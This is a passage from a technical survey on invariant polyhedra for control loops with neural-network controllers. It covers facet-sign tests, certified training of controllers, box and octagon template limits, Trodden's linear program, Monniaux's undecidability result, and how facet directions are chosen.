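By symmetry, three facets are enough:

- On x₁ = 1, the third inequality forces x₂ ≤ 0. Hence ẋ₁ = x₂ ≤ 0.
- On x₂ = 1, the third inequality forces x₁ to lie between −1 and 0. Hence ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − 3 ≤ −1.
- On x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate x₂ − 2x₁ − 3x₂ = −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

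The velocity never points outward on any facet, so the hexagon is invariant. The slanted facets cut off the corner of the square where the mass is far to the right and still moving right.

A parallelotope works too. With this controller, 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ decay independently, at rates 1 and 2. The set |2x₁ + x₂| ≤ ½, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ ½ is therefore invariant, as is any other parallelotope around the origin with these directions. The Jordan decomposition finds these directions. But a parallelotope in n dimensions has exactly n pairs of facets, so the hexagon, which has three pairs in the plane, is not a parallelotope.

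### More facet pairs than state variables

Harapanahalli and Coogan extended the sign test to such sets in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*. Let H be a matrix with one row for each of m pairs of opposite facets, where m may exceed n, and let y = Hx. For the hexagon, y has three entries, x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂. The polyhedron l ≤ Hx ≤ h then corresponds to the slice of the m-dimensional box l ≤ y ≤ h that lies in the plane of all points Hx. For the hexagon, this plane is y₁ + y₂ = y₃.

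To apply the embedding system to the m-dimensional box, we need a differential equation for y alone. That takes a left inverse of H, a matrix H⁺ with H⁺H equal to the identity, which recovers x from y. The lifted system is

ẏ = H f(H⁺y, w).

If y starts on the slicing plane, it stays there and follows Hx exactly. Off the plane, its motion has no physical meaning and depends on the choice of left inverse. When m > n, H has infinitely many left inverses, all of the form H† + ηNᵀ, where H† is the standard pseudoinverse, the columns of N are a basis for the vectors orthogonal to every column of H, and η is an arbitrary matrix.

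Harapanahalli and Coogan shrink each face of the m-dimensional box before bounding it, because most of the face lies off the plane and bounding all of it would be too pessimistic. This step is called interval refinement. Each equation that holds on the plane gives a second range for every variable in it. On the hexagon's face y₁ = 1, the equation y₂ = y₃ − y₁ limits y₂ to between −2 and 0. Combined with the original range of −1 to 1, this leaves −1 to 0. Similarly, y₃ = y₁ + y₂ leaves 0 to 1 for y₃. The refined box still contains every point of the face that corresponds to a real state.

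For the hexagon with the pseudoinverse, the bounds on the outward speeds of the three upper faces are ⅔, ⅔ and 0 without refinement, and the test fails. With refinement, the bounds are 0, −1 and −4/3, and the test passes. By symmetry, the lower faces give the same numbers with opposite signs.

The choice of left inverse matters as well:

| How x is recovered from y | Face x₁ = 1 | Face x₂ = 1 | Face x₁ + x₂ = 1 |
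|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₂ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₃ − y₁ | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Pseudoinverse | 0 | −1 | −4/3 |
| True largest outward speed | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Every row is a valid bound, since all left inverses agree on the slicing plane, but only the last row is exact on all three faces. One could use a different left inverse for each face and keep the best bound, which would be exact here. Harapanahalli and Coogan instead use a single left inverse and optimise η. They found this choice crucial in practice.

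### Training the network to pass the test

So far the network has been fixed, and the search has been for offsets. Harapanahalli and Coogan reverse this. They fix H and the limits l and h in advance and change the network until the polyhedron passes. The loss that training minimises is

data loss + λ · Σ_i [ReLU(ḣ_i + ε) + ReLU(−l̇_i + ε)],

where the sum runs over the m pairs of facets. The data loss measures how well the network does its ordinary job, such as imitating another controller. The second part is a penalty on faces that move outwards, or that move inwards more slowly than a small margin ε. It drops to zero once every face has the margin, and from then on training improves only the data loss. The weight λ sets how strongly the penalty counts.

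Each round computes bounds on the 2m face speeds, then adjusts the network's weights and η by gradient descent. Training stops as soon as all the bounds have the right sign, which is itself the proof, so no separate verification step is needed. Because the penalty uses these bounds, including their looseness, gradient descent also pushes the network towards weights that make it easy to bound.

Training is not guaranteed to produce the correct signs. Harapanahalli and Coogan would have preferred a hard constraint, but neural networks usually require unconstrained optimisation, so they use a penalty and hope it reaches zero.

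### The segway comparison

The first experiment uses a model of a segway whose state variables are the tilt angle, the forward velocity and the rate of tilt. Each of the model's 11 physical parameters may be wrong by up to 2 per cent. The method treats these errors as disturbances, divides each range in half, and takes the worst face speed over the resulting 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and is trained to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator. H comes from the Jordan decomposition of the segway under that regulator. It is square, so the polyhedron is a parallelotope and the experiment does not use the extra facets that lifting allows.

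They compare their result with an earlier method, *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which learns a matrix P together with the controller to make the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c invariant. During training, FI-ODE samples states mainly on the ellipsoid's surface and penalises those where xᵀPx does not decrease fast enough. Afterwards, it covers the surface with a fine grid of points and uses CROWN to check a small neighbourhood of each one. This applies Nagumo's condition to a curved boundary.

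| Method | Volume of the invariant set | Setup | Training and certification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parallelotope | 0.00152 | 139 s | 11.4 s | 150.4 s |
| FI-ODE | 0.158 | none | 2,758 s | 2,758 s |

The setup time is spent compiling the program for a graphics processor. Overall, the parallelotope method was about 18 times faster, and its set had about a hundredth of the volume, equivalent to shrinking a set by a factor of 4.7 in every direction.

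Both ratios need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues report 96.7 seconds for training and 3,285.3 seconds for certification from their own runs on an ordinary processor. Almost all of the certification time comes from the uncertain parameters, which they also cover with a grid. Without parameter errors, certification took 3.1 seconds. So for this three-variable system, covering the surface with points is fast, and the speed advantage depends on having 11 uncertain parameters. However, the number of points needed to cover a surface grows exponentially with the number of state variables, while the number of faces grows only linearly.

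Accounting for parameter errors is worth the extra effort. One of Huang and colleagues' networks had a valid certificate for the exact parameters, and all its simulated trajectories stayed inside the set. With parameter errors chosen adversarially, within the same 2 per cent limit, only 68.9 per cent of trajectories stayed inside. Adding adversarial training raised this to 100 per cent, and that network also received the certificate that covers parameter errors.

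Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect that FI-ODE achieves a larger volume because it can shape its set during training. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it, because H and the limits, −2 to 2 in each new coordinate, determine the volume before training begins. The 0.00152 they report is the size they specified. Finding the largest volume the method can achieve would require raising the limits until training fails, and they report no such runs.

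### A platoon with up to 56 state variables

The second experiment tests how the method scales. A platoon has N vehicles on a line, each with a position p and a velocity v. They all use copies of the same network, which has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Every third vehicle measures its own state and its position and velocity relative to the next such vehicle on either side. The others measure only the differences from their immediate neighbours. Each vehicle's acceleration saturates at 10 and may be off by 10 per cent.

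Each vehicle gets a hexagon of the same kind as the mass on a line. For the first vehicle it is

|p| ≤ 0.1, |v| ≤ 0.1, |p + v| ≤ 0.08.

The hexagons of the second and third vehicles are three and nine times as large, and the pattern then repeats. The third limit is slightly below 0.1 so that v ≤ −0.02 on the facet p = 0.1. The position there decreases by at least 0.02 per unit of time whatever the network does. This minimum rate equals the margin ε in the penalty. With a limit of 0.1, as in the earlier hexagon, the velocity could be zero on that facet, and no amount of training would produce a margin.

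| Vehicles | State variables | Facet pairs | Setup | Training | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 35.8 s | 6.90 s | 724 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64.4 s | 57.7 s | 725 |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 s | 170 s | 807 |
| 22 | 44 | 66 | 264 s | 408 s | 890 |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 s | 1,040 s | 1,267 |

Training succeeded at every size. With seven times as many vehicles, each training step took about 86 times as long, so the time per step grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of state variables. This is much slower than exponential growth, and 56 state variables are far too many to cover with a grid of points.

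The platoon is a favourable case, though. Each vehicle's command depends on the states of at most three vehicles, so every face speed involves at most six state variables however long the platoon is, and the bounds should not get looser as N grows. A system whose 56 variables all affect one another would be a harder test. The experiment also used no data loss, so the network was trained only to make the polyhedron invariant. It shows that training can produce an invariant polyhedron at this size, but not how much performance a useful controller would lose to get one.

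### What fixing the polyhedron costs

Fixing the polyhedron makes training simple and fast, but choosing the polyhedron becomes the hard part. With a box for the mass on a line, the penalty would never reach zero. The training run would look the same as one that had got stuck, so you can't tell from a failed run whether to change the polyhedron or train for longer.

Even with well-chosen directions, offsets that are too small may be impossible to hold against the disturbance, and offsets that are too large may let the polyhedron reach states where the actuators saturate. Some of this can be repaired after training, because the trained network and its polyhedron are a valid starting point for the embedding system. One could run that system backwards to look for a larger invariant set with the same directions, or forwards to look for a smaller one. Harapanahalli and Coogan don't try this, but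 they plan to make the polyhedron part of the optimisation.

Several methods already adapt the set, but none uses a polyhedron. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller together with a function whose level set is the invariant region, tries to maximize the certified volume, and verifies the result with α,β-CROWN. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) also learns a controller and a certificate together, in continuous time, and enlarges the training region as it goes. In *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026), Madabushi, Harapanahalli and colleagues tune a tracking controller for a simplified walking robot to maximize the size of its invariant set. They follow an ellipsoid through one stride, and if everything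 in it lands strictly inside the starting ellipsoid, the tube it swept out is invariant.

The ellipsoid in that work changes shape as it evolves. *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025) gives the general theory, using an embedding system in which both the directions and the offsets change. The theory is designed for reachable sets, and changing the directions complicates the argument for nested invariant sets. The embedding system preserves order only between sets that have the same centre and directions and differ in their offsets. Once the directions change, a later set need not lie inside an earlier one, so containment has to be checked separately.

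Another option is to keep the polyhedron fixed and get rid of the penalty. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, criticise penalties because safety then competes with performance, and because training may never converge to a safe network. They work in discrete time and add a final layer that corrects the network's command. For a linear machine and a polyhedron P(b), a command u keeps the next state inside for every disturbance if

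(c_iB)·u ≤ b_i − c_i·Ax − d_i for every i,

where d_i is the largest value of c_i·w. At a given state x these are linear inequalities in u, and the layer replaces the network's command with the nearest one that satisfies them. The loop is then safe at every moment of training, even with random weights. Chung and Kousik also allow unions of polyhedra, with a second network that picks which one to aim for, and they tested the method on double integrators, the discrete-time relatives of the mass on a line.

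The correction works only if every state in the set has at least one safe command, so the polyhedron must be one that some controller can make invariant, and finding such a set takes a separate computation. The controller must also solve a small optimisation problem for each command, whereas a network successfully trained with the penalty runs as an ordinary network.

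## Which invariant sets can boxes, octagons and other fixed templates not express?

No controller can make a box of positions and velocities invariant for a mass driven by a force, but a hexagon with slanted facets can be invariant. For linear loops, x⁺ = Ax, we can work out exactly which templates express an invariant set. Much of the answer also applies to loops with a ReLU controller, because these loops are piecewise linear.

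### The exact condition for a linear loop

For a linear loop, each facet test is a linear program. If P(b) is not empty and the maximum of c_i·Ax over it is finite, then by duality that maximum equals the smallest value of λ·b over all non-negative row vectors λ with λC = c_iA. Facet i therefore passes exactly when some such λ has λ·b ≤ b_i. Stacking one such λ for each facet as the rows of a matrix H gives the certificate stated earlier for linear loops.

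**The Farkas condition.** A non-empty P(b) is invariant under x⁺ = Ax exactly when some matrix H with non-negative entries satisfies HC = CA and Hb ≤ b.

For one direction, if Cx ≤ b, then C(Ax) = HCx ≤ Hb ≤ b, where the first inequality holds because H is non-negative. The other direction uses duality or, equivalently, Farkas' lemma, which states that any linear inequality implied by a solvable system of linear inequalities is at most as strong as some non-negative combination of the inequalities in that system.

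In *A Novel Unified Approach to Invariance Conditions for a Linear Dynamical System*, Horváth, Song and Terlaky (2014) credit Hennet with the proof by Farkas' lemma. They recommend solving for H one row at a time, because a single row without a solution proves that the polyhedron is not invariant.

The equation HC = CA involves the template but not the offsets. It can fail when the template does not constrain some direction v, meaning that Cv = 0. The polyhedron is then unbounded along v, so if Av has any effect on a template row, some state in the polyhedron leaves it. A template can therefore omit a quantity only if that quantity never influences the ones it constrains. In the car-following example, the template that omitted absolute position could work because moving both cars the same distance along the road doesn't change the gap, but a template that constrained the gap and not the speeds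 would fail.

If the template bounds the set on every side, HC = CA always has a non-negative solution, and only Hb ≤ b can fail.

### Boxes lose the signs in A

Take a box centred on the origin with half-widths h₁, …, h_n. The i-th entry of Ax is largest at the corner where every term a_ij·x_j is positive, and its value there is the sum of |a_ij|·h_j. The box is therefore invariant exactly when

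|A|h ≤ h,

where |A| is A with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

Whether such an h exists depends on the spectral radius of |A|, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If it is below 1, the series I + |A| + |A|² + … converges, and multiplying its sum by the vector of ones gives suitable half-widths. If it is above 1, no positive h works, because |A|h ≤ h would imply |A|ᵏh ≤ h for every k, but the powers of |A| grow without limit. If it is exactly 1, such an h exists for some matrices and not others.

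Moving the box off-centre doesn't help. The difference between two trajectories also follows x⁺ = Ax, so the side lengths s of any invariant box satisfy |A|s ≤ s, and the centred box with half-widths s is invariant too.

Stability depends on the spectral radius of A, which is never larger than that of |A| but can be much smaller. The two are equal when A has no negative entries or is triangular, meaning each variable depends only on itself and earlier ones. Feedback control usually produces neither kind of matrix, since a controller counteracts deviations, which puts negative entries into A. The loop may be stable only because terms of opposite sign cancel, but a box always has a corner where those terms have the same sign and add up.

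### A rotating loop

The simplest loop with such cancellation rotates the state by an angle θ and scales it by r at each step. It is stable for every r < 1. But with θ = 45° and r = 0.9, every entry of |A| is about 0.636, so the spectral radius of |A| is 1.27 and no box is invariant.

Gawlitza and Monniaux use the same turn, with r = 1, as another example, like their counter, of a set that contains every reachable state but is not invariant. A state that starts at (1, 0) always stays in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, but the turn takes the corner (1, 1) outside the square, to a point on an axis at distance √2 from the origin.

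Now take a template of m evenly spaced facet directions, with m even so that the facets come in opposite pairs. The regular m-gon with offsets 1 has its corners at distance 1/cos(π/m), halfway between facet directions. Let δ be the distance from θ to the nearest multiple of 2π/m. After the turn, the corner nearest to a given facet direction is at an angle π/m − δ from it, so the new offset is r·cos(π/m − δ)/cos(π/m). The polygon is therefore invariant exactly when

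r ≤ cos(π/m)/cos(π/m − δ).

If the regular m-gon is not invariant, changing the offsets does not help. Suppose some bounded polygon with these facet directions and a non-empty interior is invariant. Then every copy of it rotated by a multiple of 2π/m is also invariant. The Minkowski sum of the m copies is a regular m-gon, which is invariant too because the loop is linear.

| Facet directions m | Largest r at the worst angle | Largest r for θ = 10° |
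|---|---|---|
| 4 (box) | 0.707 | 0.863 |
| 8 (octagon) | 0.924 | 0.946 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| 32 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

When θ is a multiple of 2π/m, the rotation maps the polygon onto itself, and any r up to 1 works. An octagon is therefore invariant for the 45° loop, although no box is. At the worst angle, halfway between two multiples of 2π/m, the limit on r is cos(π/m). A template that works at every angle therefore needs 23 directions for r = 0.99, 71 for r = 0.999 and 223 for r = 0.9999.

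Shortening the time step doesn't help, because it brings θ towards 0 as well as r towards 1. If the state turns at rate ω and shrinks at rate σ in continuous time, the condition for short time steps becomes σ ≥ ω·tan(π/m). A box therefore works only if the oscillation shrinks to at most 0.2 per cent of its size in one full turn. The limit is about 7 per cent for an octagon and 54 per cent for a template with 32 directions. Templates with few directions are therefore a poor match for lightly damped oscillations.

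### Some polyhedron works for every stable linear loop

These failures come from fixing the facets in advance. *Polyhedral control design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2025) describes how to construct an invariant polytope (a bounded polyhedron) for any stable linear loop. The construction starts with a small box W around the origin. Since the loop is stable, AᴺW fits inside αW for some number of steps N and some α < 1. The construction adds the sets W, AW, …, Aᴺ⁻¹W point by point and scales the sum by 1/(1 − α). The loop maps the resulting polytope into itself even when a disturbance from W is added at every step.

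However, the number of facets has no fixed limit. *Elliptic polytopes and invariant norms of linear operators* (2021) notes that the number of vertices may become very large when the spectral radius is close to 1.

At r = 1, it can become infinite. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) considers a rotation through an irrational fraction of a full turn, starting from a point on the unit circle. The trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. The disc is invariant, but the only invariant polyhedron containing the starting point is the whole plane, and the same is true of finite unions of closed polyhedra. The machine that Karg and Lucia controlled turns through one radian per step, which is also an irrational fraction of a full turn, so their ten-sided polygon is invariant only because of the controller.

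### What a disturbance changes

Adding a disturbance changes the second half of the Farkas condition to Hb + d ≤ b, which sets a minimum size for invariant sets. For boxes, if the disturbance can push every variable in both directions, the spectral radius of |A| must now be strictly below 1.

A poor template also makes the smallest invariant set it can express larger than necessary. For the rotating loop with θ = 22.5° and r = 0.9, allowing any disturbance vector of length up to 1, the true smallest invariant set is a disc of radius 10. No box is invariant. The smallest invariant octagon has offsets of 38.7, because r is close to the octagon's limit of 0.924. With 16 directions, 22.5° is a multiple of the spacing, so the offsets drop to 10.

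*A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set* (Trodden, 2015) finds the smallest invariant set in a given template with one linear program. The method requires a stable loop and a disturbance that can push the state in every direction. The program maximises the sum of the offsets b, subject to b ≤ Φ(b). Its unknowns are b and, for each facet, a state in P(b) whose successor reaches far enough in that facet's direction. The program is unbounded exactly when no bounded invariant set with that template exists.

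For a linear loop, maximising finds the smallest set because Φ has only one fixed point. If there were two different fixed points a and b, with b having the larger offset in some row, we could shrink b by the factor α < 1 at which αb ≤ a and the two agree in some row p. Shrinking b scales the loop's own contribution to Φ(b) but leaves the disturbance's share unchanged, so Φ(αb) exceeds αb in every row. This contradicts monotonicity, which gives Φ_p(αb) ≤ Φ_p(a) = a_p = αb_p. With a single fixed point, tightening from any bounded invariant set reaches the smallest one. The one-dimensional ReLU loop with fixed points at 0.5, 1.25 and 3.5 shows that neural loops don't have this guarantee.

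Trodden tested the program on a mass driven by a force in discrete time, under two linear controllers. The spectral radius of A is 0.43 for one controller and 0.80 for the other, but for |A| it is exactly 1 and about 1.09, so neither loop has an invariant box under the disturbance. Four axis directions would therefore have failed, and the smallest number he tried was six. Solving the program took 0.005 seconds with six directions and 0.3 seconds with 172. Iterating upwards from zero offsets gave the same sets but took 1.7 and 90 seconds.

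### ReLU loops near an equilibrium

Suppose a ReLU loop with a linear plant has an equilibrium x* without disturbance, and no neuron is at its switching point there. The network is then affine on a region around x*. If x now denotes the state's deviation from x*, the loop in that region is x⁺ = A*x + w with A* = A + BK, where K is the network's slope there. All the linear results apply to any polyhedron inside the region.

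This gives a quick check to run before any neural verifier. It computes A*, then tests the spectral radius of |A*| for boxes or runs Trodden's program on A* for other templates. If the check fails, no polyhedron with that template inside the region is invariant. If it succeeds and the resulting set fits inside the region, that set is already invariant for the neural loop.

When the check fails, a larger invariant set may still exist. The one-neuron loop is an example. Its equilibrium is (½, ½), where the neuron is on, and

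A* = [½, ½; −½, −½],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The square of this matrix is zero, so without disturbance nearby states reach the equilibrium in two steps. But every entry of |A*| is ½, so its spectral radius is 1. Let the disturbance be at most ε instead of ½. A box inside the region would need

h₁ ≥ ½h₁ + ½h₂ and h₂ ≥ ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ε.

Adding these gives 0 ≥ ε, so no box in the region is invariant however small the disturbance is.

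Larger boxes are invariant, though. For ε up to ½, the smallest runs from −3ε to 1 + 2ε in both variables. It is invariant because the neuron switches off in the lower left corner, which caps the command at 1 and limits how far states there can overshoot. At ε = 0.01 this box is 1.05 units wide, even though x₁ eventually stays within 0.005 of its equilibrium value and x₂ within 0.015 despite the disturbance.

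The octagon template removes the problem. The set

|x₁ − ½| ≤ ½ε, |x₁ + x₂ − 1| ≤ ε

lies where the neuron is on. There x₁⁺ is half of x₁ + x₂, and x₁⁺ + x₂⁺ = 1 + w, so both inequalities hold again after one step. With the original ε = ½, x₂ stays between −0.25 and 1.25 in this set, whereas every invariant box contains the one from −1.5 to 2. Tightening a box could never have found the smaller set, however exact the solver.

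If some neurons switch exactly at the equilibrium, several linear pieces meet there. A small box centered at the equilibrium is invariant if its vector of half-widths h satisfies |A_j|h ≤ h for the matrix A_j of every piece. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because each matrix applies only to its own part of the box.

A related result suggests that such loops can need many facets. Ahmadi and Jungers (2015), in *Lower Bounds on Complexity of Lyapunov Functions for Switched Linear Systems*, study loops where an outside signal can select either of two matrices at each step. They prove that even when the dimension is fixed, for any number d there are stable loops whose stability no polytope with d or fewer facets can certify. Their result doesn't apply directly to ReLU loops, where the state determines the matrix.

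### Three reasons a search can fail

If a search finds no template polyhedron that contains the initial states, avoids the bad ones and passes the test, there are three possible reasons, and each calls for a different response.

**No invariant set exists.** The set of all reachable states is invariant, so if no suitable invariant set exists, some trajectory reaches a bad state after finitely many steps. This happens in the one-dimensional loop with two families of intervals when the initial states are [−1.3, 1.3] and the bad states are those with |x| ≥ 3. A constant disturbance of 0.25 takes the state from 1.3 past 3 at the sixth step, so only a better controller would help.

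The ascending iteration from b_I can prove that a template has no safe invariant polyhedron containing the initial states. Its offsets never exceed those of any invariant template polyhedron that contains the initial states, so if one of them passes the limit set by the safe region, no such polyhedron is safe. The proof needs only lower bounds on Φ, and the successor of any state in the current polyhedron gives one.

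Suppose the one-neuron loop with ε = 0.01 starts at the equilibrium and both variables must stay between 0.2 and 0.8. After the first step, the iteration widens the range of x₂ by 0.005 on each side per step. The range passes the limit after 60 steps, so no box can prove the loop safe, although the octagon-template set does. The remedy is to add or change facet directions.

**An invariant set exists in the template, but the bounds on Φ are too loose to detect it.** In the one-dimensional loop, if every maximum is overestimated by 0.3, no interval in the inner invariant family passes the invariance check. Confirming this cause requires a polyhedron that fails the check with the loose bounds but passes with exact ones. The remedy is a tighter relaxation, splitting or a MILP.

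To tell the three apart in practice:

1. Search for a trajectory from the initial states to a bad state, by simulation or with an attack that looks for the worst disturbance.
2. If none turns up, run the ascending iteration from b_I, using the successors of states that a fast search finds.
3. If an offset passes its safe limit, change the template. A rare bad trajectory is still possible, so only success with another template or method proves that the loop is safe.
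4. If the offsets stall inside the safe region, round them up slightly and run the exact test. If it passes, the polyhedron is invariant and any earlier failure came from loose bounds. If it fails, the solver returns a state that leaves the polyhedron. If that state also lies in the polyhedron from before rounding, resume step 2 with it; otherwise round differently.

These steps may never end. The search on a fixed grid of thresholds does end, but it rules out only polyhedra whose offsets lie on the grid.

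### Can an algorithm decide whether a polyhedral invariant exists?

For a fixed template, known algorithms can decide whether some b makes P(b) invariant and suitable if the machine is linear, the controller is a ReLU network, and linear inequalities describe the disturbance, initial and safe sets. This is because the question can then be written as a statement in linear arithmetic, and these algorithms decide all such statements, though they can take exponential time.

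The problem stays decidable when the facet directions are free, as long as the number of facets is bounded. Monniaux (2017), in *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems*, points out that the condition then becomes a polynomial formula over the real numbers, which algorithms can also decide. Neither argument covers tanh networks, whose formulas involve the exponential function.

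The question stayed open for decades when the number of facets is unlimited. Monniaux's 2017 proof of undecidability relied on programs with a quadratic test. Fijalkow and colleagues proved undecidability for unions of polyhedra when a program may apply either of two linear maps. They also gave an algorithm for closed unions when there is only one map, but left the convex case open. *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022) describes further failed attempts to settle the question for linear programs.

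*The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, September 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide whether a program with linear arithmetic has a polyhedral invariant that proves it safe, even if the program is deterministic and has only six numerical variables.

The proof starts from counter machines, very simple computers for which no algorithm can decide halting in general. Monniaux builds a program that runs such a machine and keeps a clock t and a number y, updated so that y = t(t + 1)/2. After each step of the machine, the program copies the point (t, y) and moves the copy back along this parabola, one unit of t at a time. If the copy reaches t = 0 with a negative y, the program enters a bad state. This never happens in a real run, because the points stay on the parabola.

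If the machine halts, the run has finitely many states, and Monniaux constructs a bounded polyhedral invariant around them. If it runs forever, the points on the parabola go off to infinity, and any polyhedron containing them also contains a ray along which t increases. The ray rises linearly and the parabola quadratically, so the ray eventually lies below the parabola. Moving back from a point there leads to the bad state, so the polyhedron is not a safe invariant. So a safe polyhedral invariant exists exactly when the machine halts.

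The theorem doesn't directly cover neural feedback loops, because Monniaux's program jumps discontinuously between branches and a ReLU loop is continuous. His result also leaves the problem open for two to five variables. With one variable, polyhedra are intervals and the problem is decidable.

He adds that an algorithm can always find a suitable polyhedron if one exists, by listing all candidates and testing each. This also works for a ReLU loop with a linear machine if some suitable polyhedron has rational coefficients, since a MILP can test each candidate. But if no such polyhedron exists, the search never ends.

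## How are the directions chosen, and what difference has the choice made?

Bacci and colleagues give the clearest comparison of templates on neural loops, which includes the car-following example. Their method starts from the initial states and grows a union of template polyhedra until the union already contains the next polyhedra. It never shrinks an invariant set, so the results compare facet directions but provide no evidence about tightening.

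### Three benchmarks

Each agent's network picks one of two actions at every time step. The bouncing-ball agent must keep a ball bouncing, and can either hit it downwards or do nothing. The cruise-control agent speeds up or slows down the following car. The cart-pole agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of upright. Bacci and colleagues trained several agents per task and counted how many they could prove safe within 300 seconds.

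| Benchmark | Template | Agents verified | Average steps until the union closed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Box | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Cruise control | Tailored | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, sensor error up to 0.05 | Tailored | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, ticks of 0.001 s | Tailored | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
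| Cart-pole, ticks of 0.02 s | Tailored | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The averages cover only successful runs. Boxes and octagons over all the variables failed on cruise control and on every cart-pole agent. The tailored cruise-control template has four pairs of facets, bounding the follower's acceleration, the leader's speed, the difference in speed and the distance between the cars. The cart-pole template is an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it places no bounds on the cart.

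The choice of template therefore determined whether any proof succeeded on two of the three tasks. But people who understood these systems designed the templates by hand, so the results do not show that an algorithm would find them.

A run can fail even when the agent is safe, because it times out or its polyhedra are too coarse. The drop from 20 to 5 therefore doesn't establish Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that few cruise-control agents stay safe under sensor noise. The starting values they print for this task also can't all be right, though this seems more likely to be a misprint than a faulty proof. The follower starts at 36 metres per second behind a leader at 28, so if it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the gap shrinks by about 32 metres before their speeds match. The smallest starting gap is 30 metres, so no controller could avoid a crash from there.

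The cart-pole proofs also have a gap, because they cover only cart positions and speeds that keep the size of every neuron's input below M, a constant in the MILP. The template leaves position and speed unbounded, and the network receives both. No finite M is large enough for a neuron that responds to an unbounded position. M therefore restricts the states that the proofs cover, although Bacci and colleagues say it puts no bounds on them.

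### Why extra directions can hurt, and when they cannot

Octagons failed on cruise control because they also bound the cars' positions along the road, which grow forever, so the union never closes. Extra directions also slow the computation. An octagon over n variables has 2n² directions, so the six cruise-control variables require 72, compared with eight in the tailored template.

If tightening allows infinite offsets, adding rows to a template never removes an invariant set that the template could already express, because a facet with an infinite offset imposes no constraint and passes the test automatically. With exact maxima, the extended template also gives a set at least as small after every tightening step, because its successors are among those of the original template's set. The only extra computation is one maximisation per added row at each step. Methods that fix the offsets or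 their proportions in advance, such as scaling or training a network to fit a polyhedron, don't have this guarantee, because each new facet adds a test that can fail.

New directions can also be added partway through. Suppose S is invariant, and T is any subset of S that contains all successors of states in S. Every state in T is also in S, so its successors lie in T, and T is invariant. We can therefore keep the facets of S, compute how far the successors of its states extend in some new directions, and add facets at those offsets.

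This can free a tightening that has stalled. With disturbances up to ½, box tightening of the one-neuron loop stops at the box from −1.5 to 2 in both variables. Now add facets that bound x₁ + x₂. After one step this sum is 1 + w if the neuron is on, and 1 + ½x₁ + 1½x₂ + w if it is off. Exact tightening continues as follows:

| Step | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Range of x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
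| 0 | −1.5 to 2 | −1.5 to 2 | −3 to 4 |
| 1 | −1.5 to 2 | −1.5 to 2 | −2.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | −1.25 to 0.75 | −1 to 2 | −2.25 to 1.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 1.88 | −0.81 to 1.5 |
| 6 | −0.08 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 1.58 | 0.17 to 1.5 |
| Limit | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

One extra pair of facets reduces the area from 12.25 to 0.5, so a way to find such a pair without knowing the answer in advance would be useful.

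### Directions that the loop maps onto each other

For a linear loop x⁺ = Ax, the value of c·x⁺ equals (cA)·x, so how far the next states extend in direction c depends on how far the current set extends in direction cA. If cA is a multiple of a template row, a facet already bounds that extent. Otherwise, the bound has to come from a combination of other facets and can be much larger.

This suggests a simple rule of adding the row cA for each row c, then repeating. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues proposed a similar heuristic for programs. For the loop that rotates the state by 45 degrees per step, one round turns the box template into the octagon template, and a second round adds nothing. For most angles the process never ends, so one has to stop at some point and accept a loss.

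A left eigenvector of A is a row c with cA = μc for some number μ, its eigenvalue. If μ is real, multiplying c by A gives no new direction. If also |μ| < 1 and the disturbance w is symmetric, the pair of facets |c·x| ≤ h meets the invariance condition without any other facets whenever h ≥ d/(1 − |μ|), where d is the largest value of c·w. If μ is complex, let p and q be the real and imaginary parts of c. The loop rotates and scales the pair (p·x, q·x), so the plane of p and q needs several directions, spaced evenly in these two coordinates.

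For a neural loop, A is the linearisation at the equilibrium. Near the equilibrium of the one-neuron loop,

(1, 1)A* = (0, 0) and (1, 0)A* = ½(1, 1).

The row (1, 1) is a left eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, and (1, 0) maps to a multiple of it. When there are too few eigenvectors, the Jordan decomposition arranges rows in such chains. Harapanahalli and colleagues used it for a two-vehicle system with eight variables. Here it gives exactly the directions needed in the last table, and the resulting parallelotope is the smallest invariant set of any shape that contains the equilibrium for this loop.

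Eigenvectors can also be a poor choice. Consider

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.89x₂.

The square where both variables lie between −1 and 1 is invariant. The left eigenvectors are (1, 10) and (0, 1), which are almost parallel because the eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.89, are almost equal. The smallest parallelotope with these directions that contains the square stretches to x₁ = 21. Keeping the axis directions in the template as well avoids this and adds only one pair of facets here.

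### Principal components of simulated trajectories

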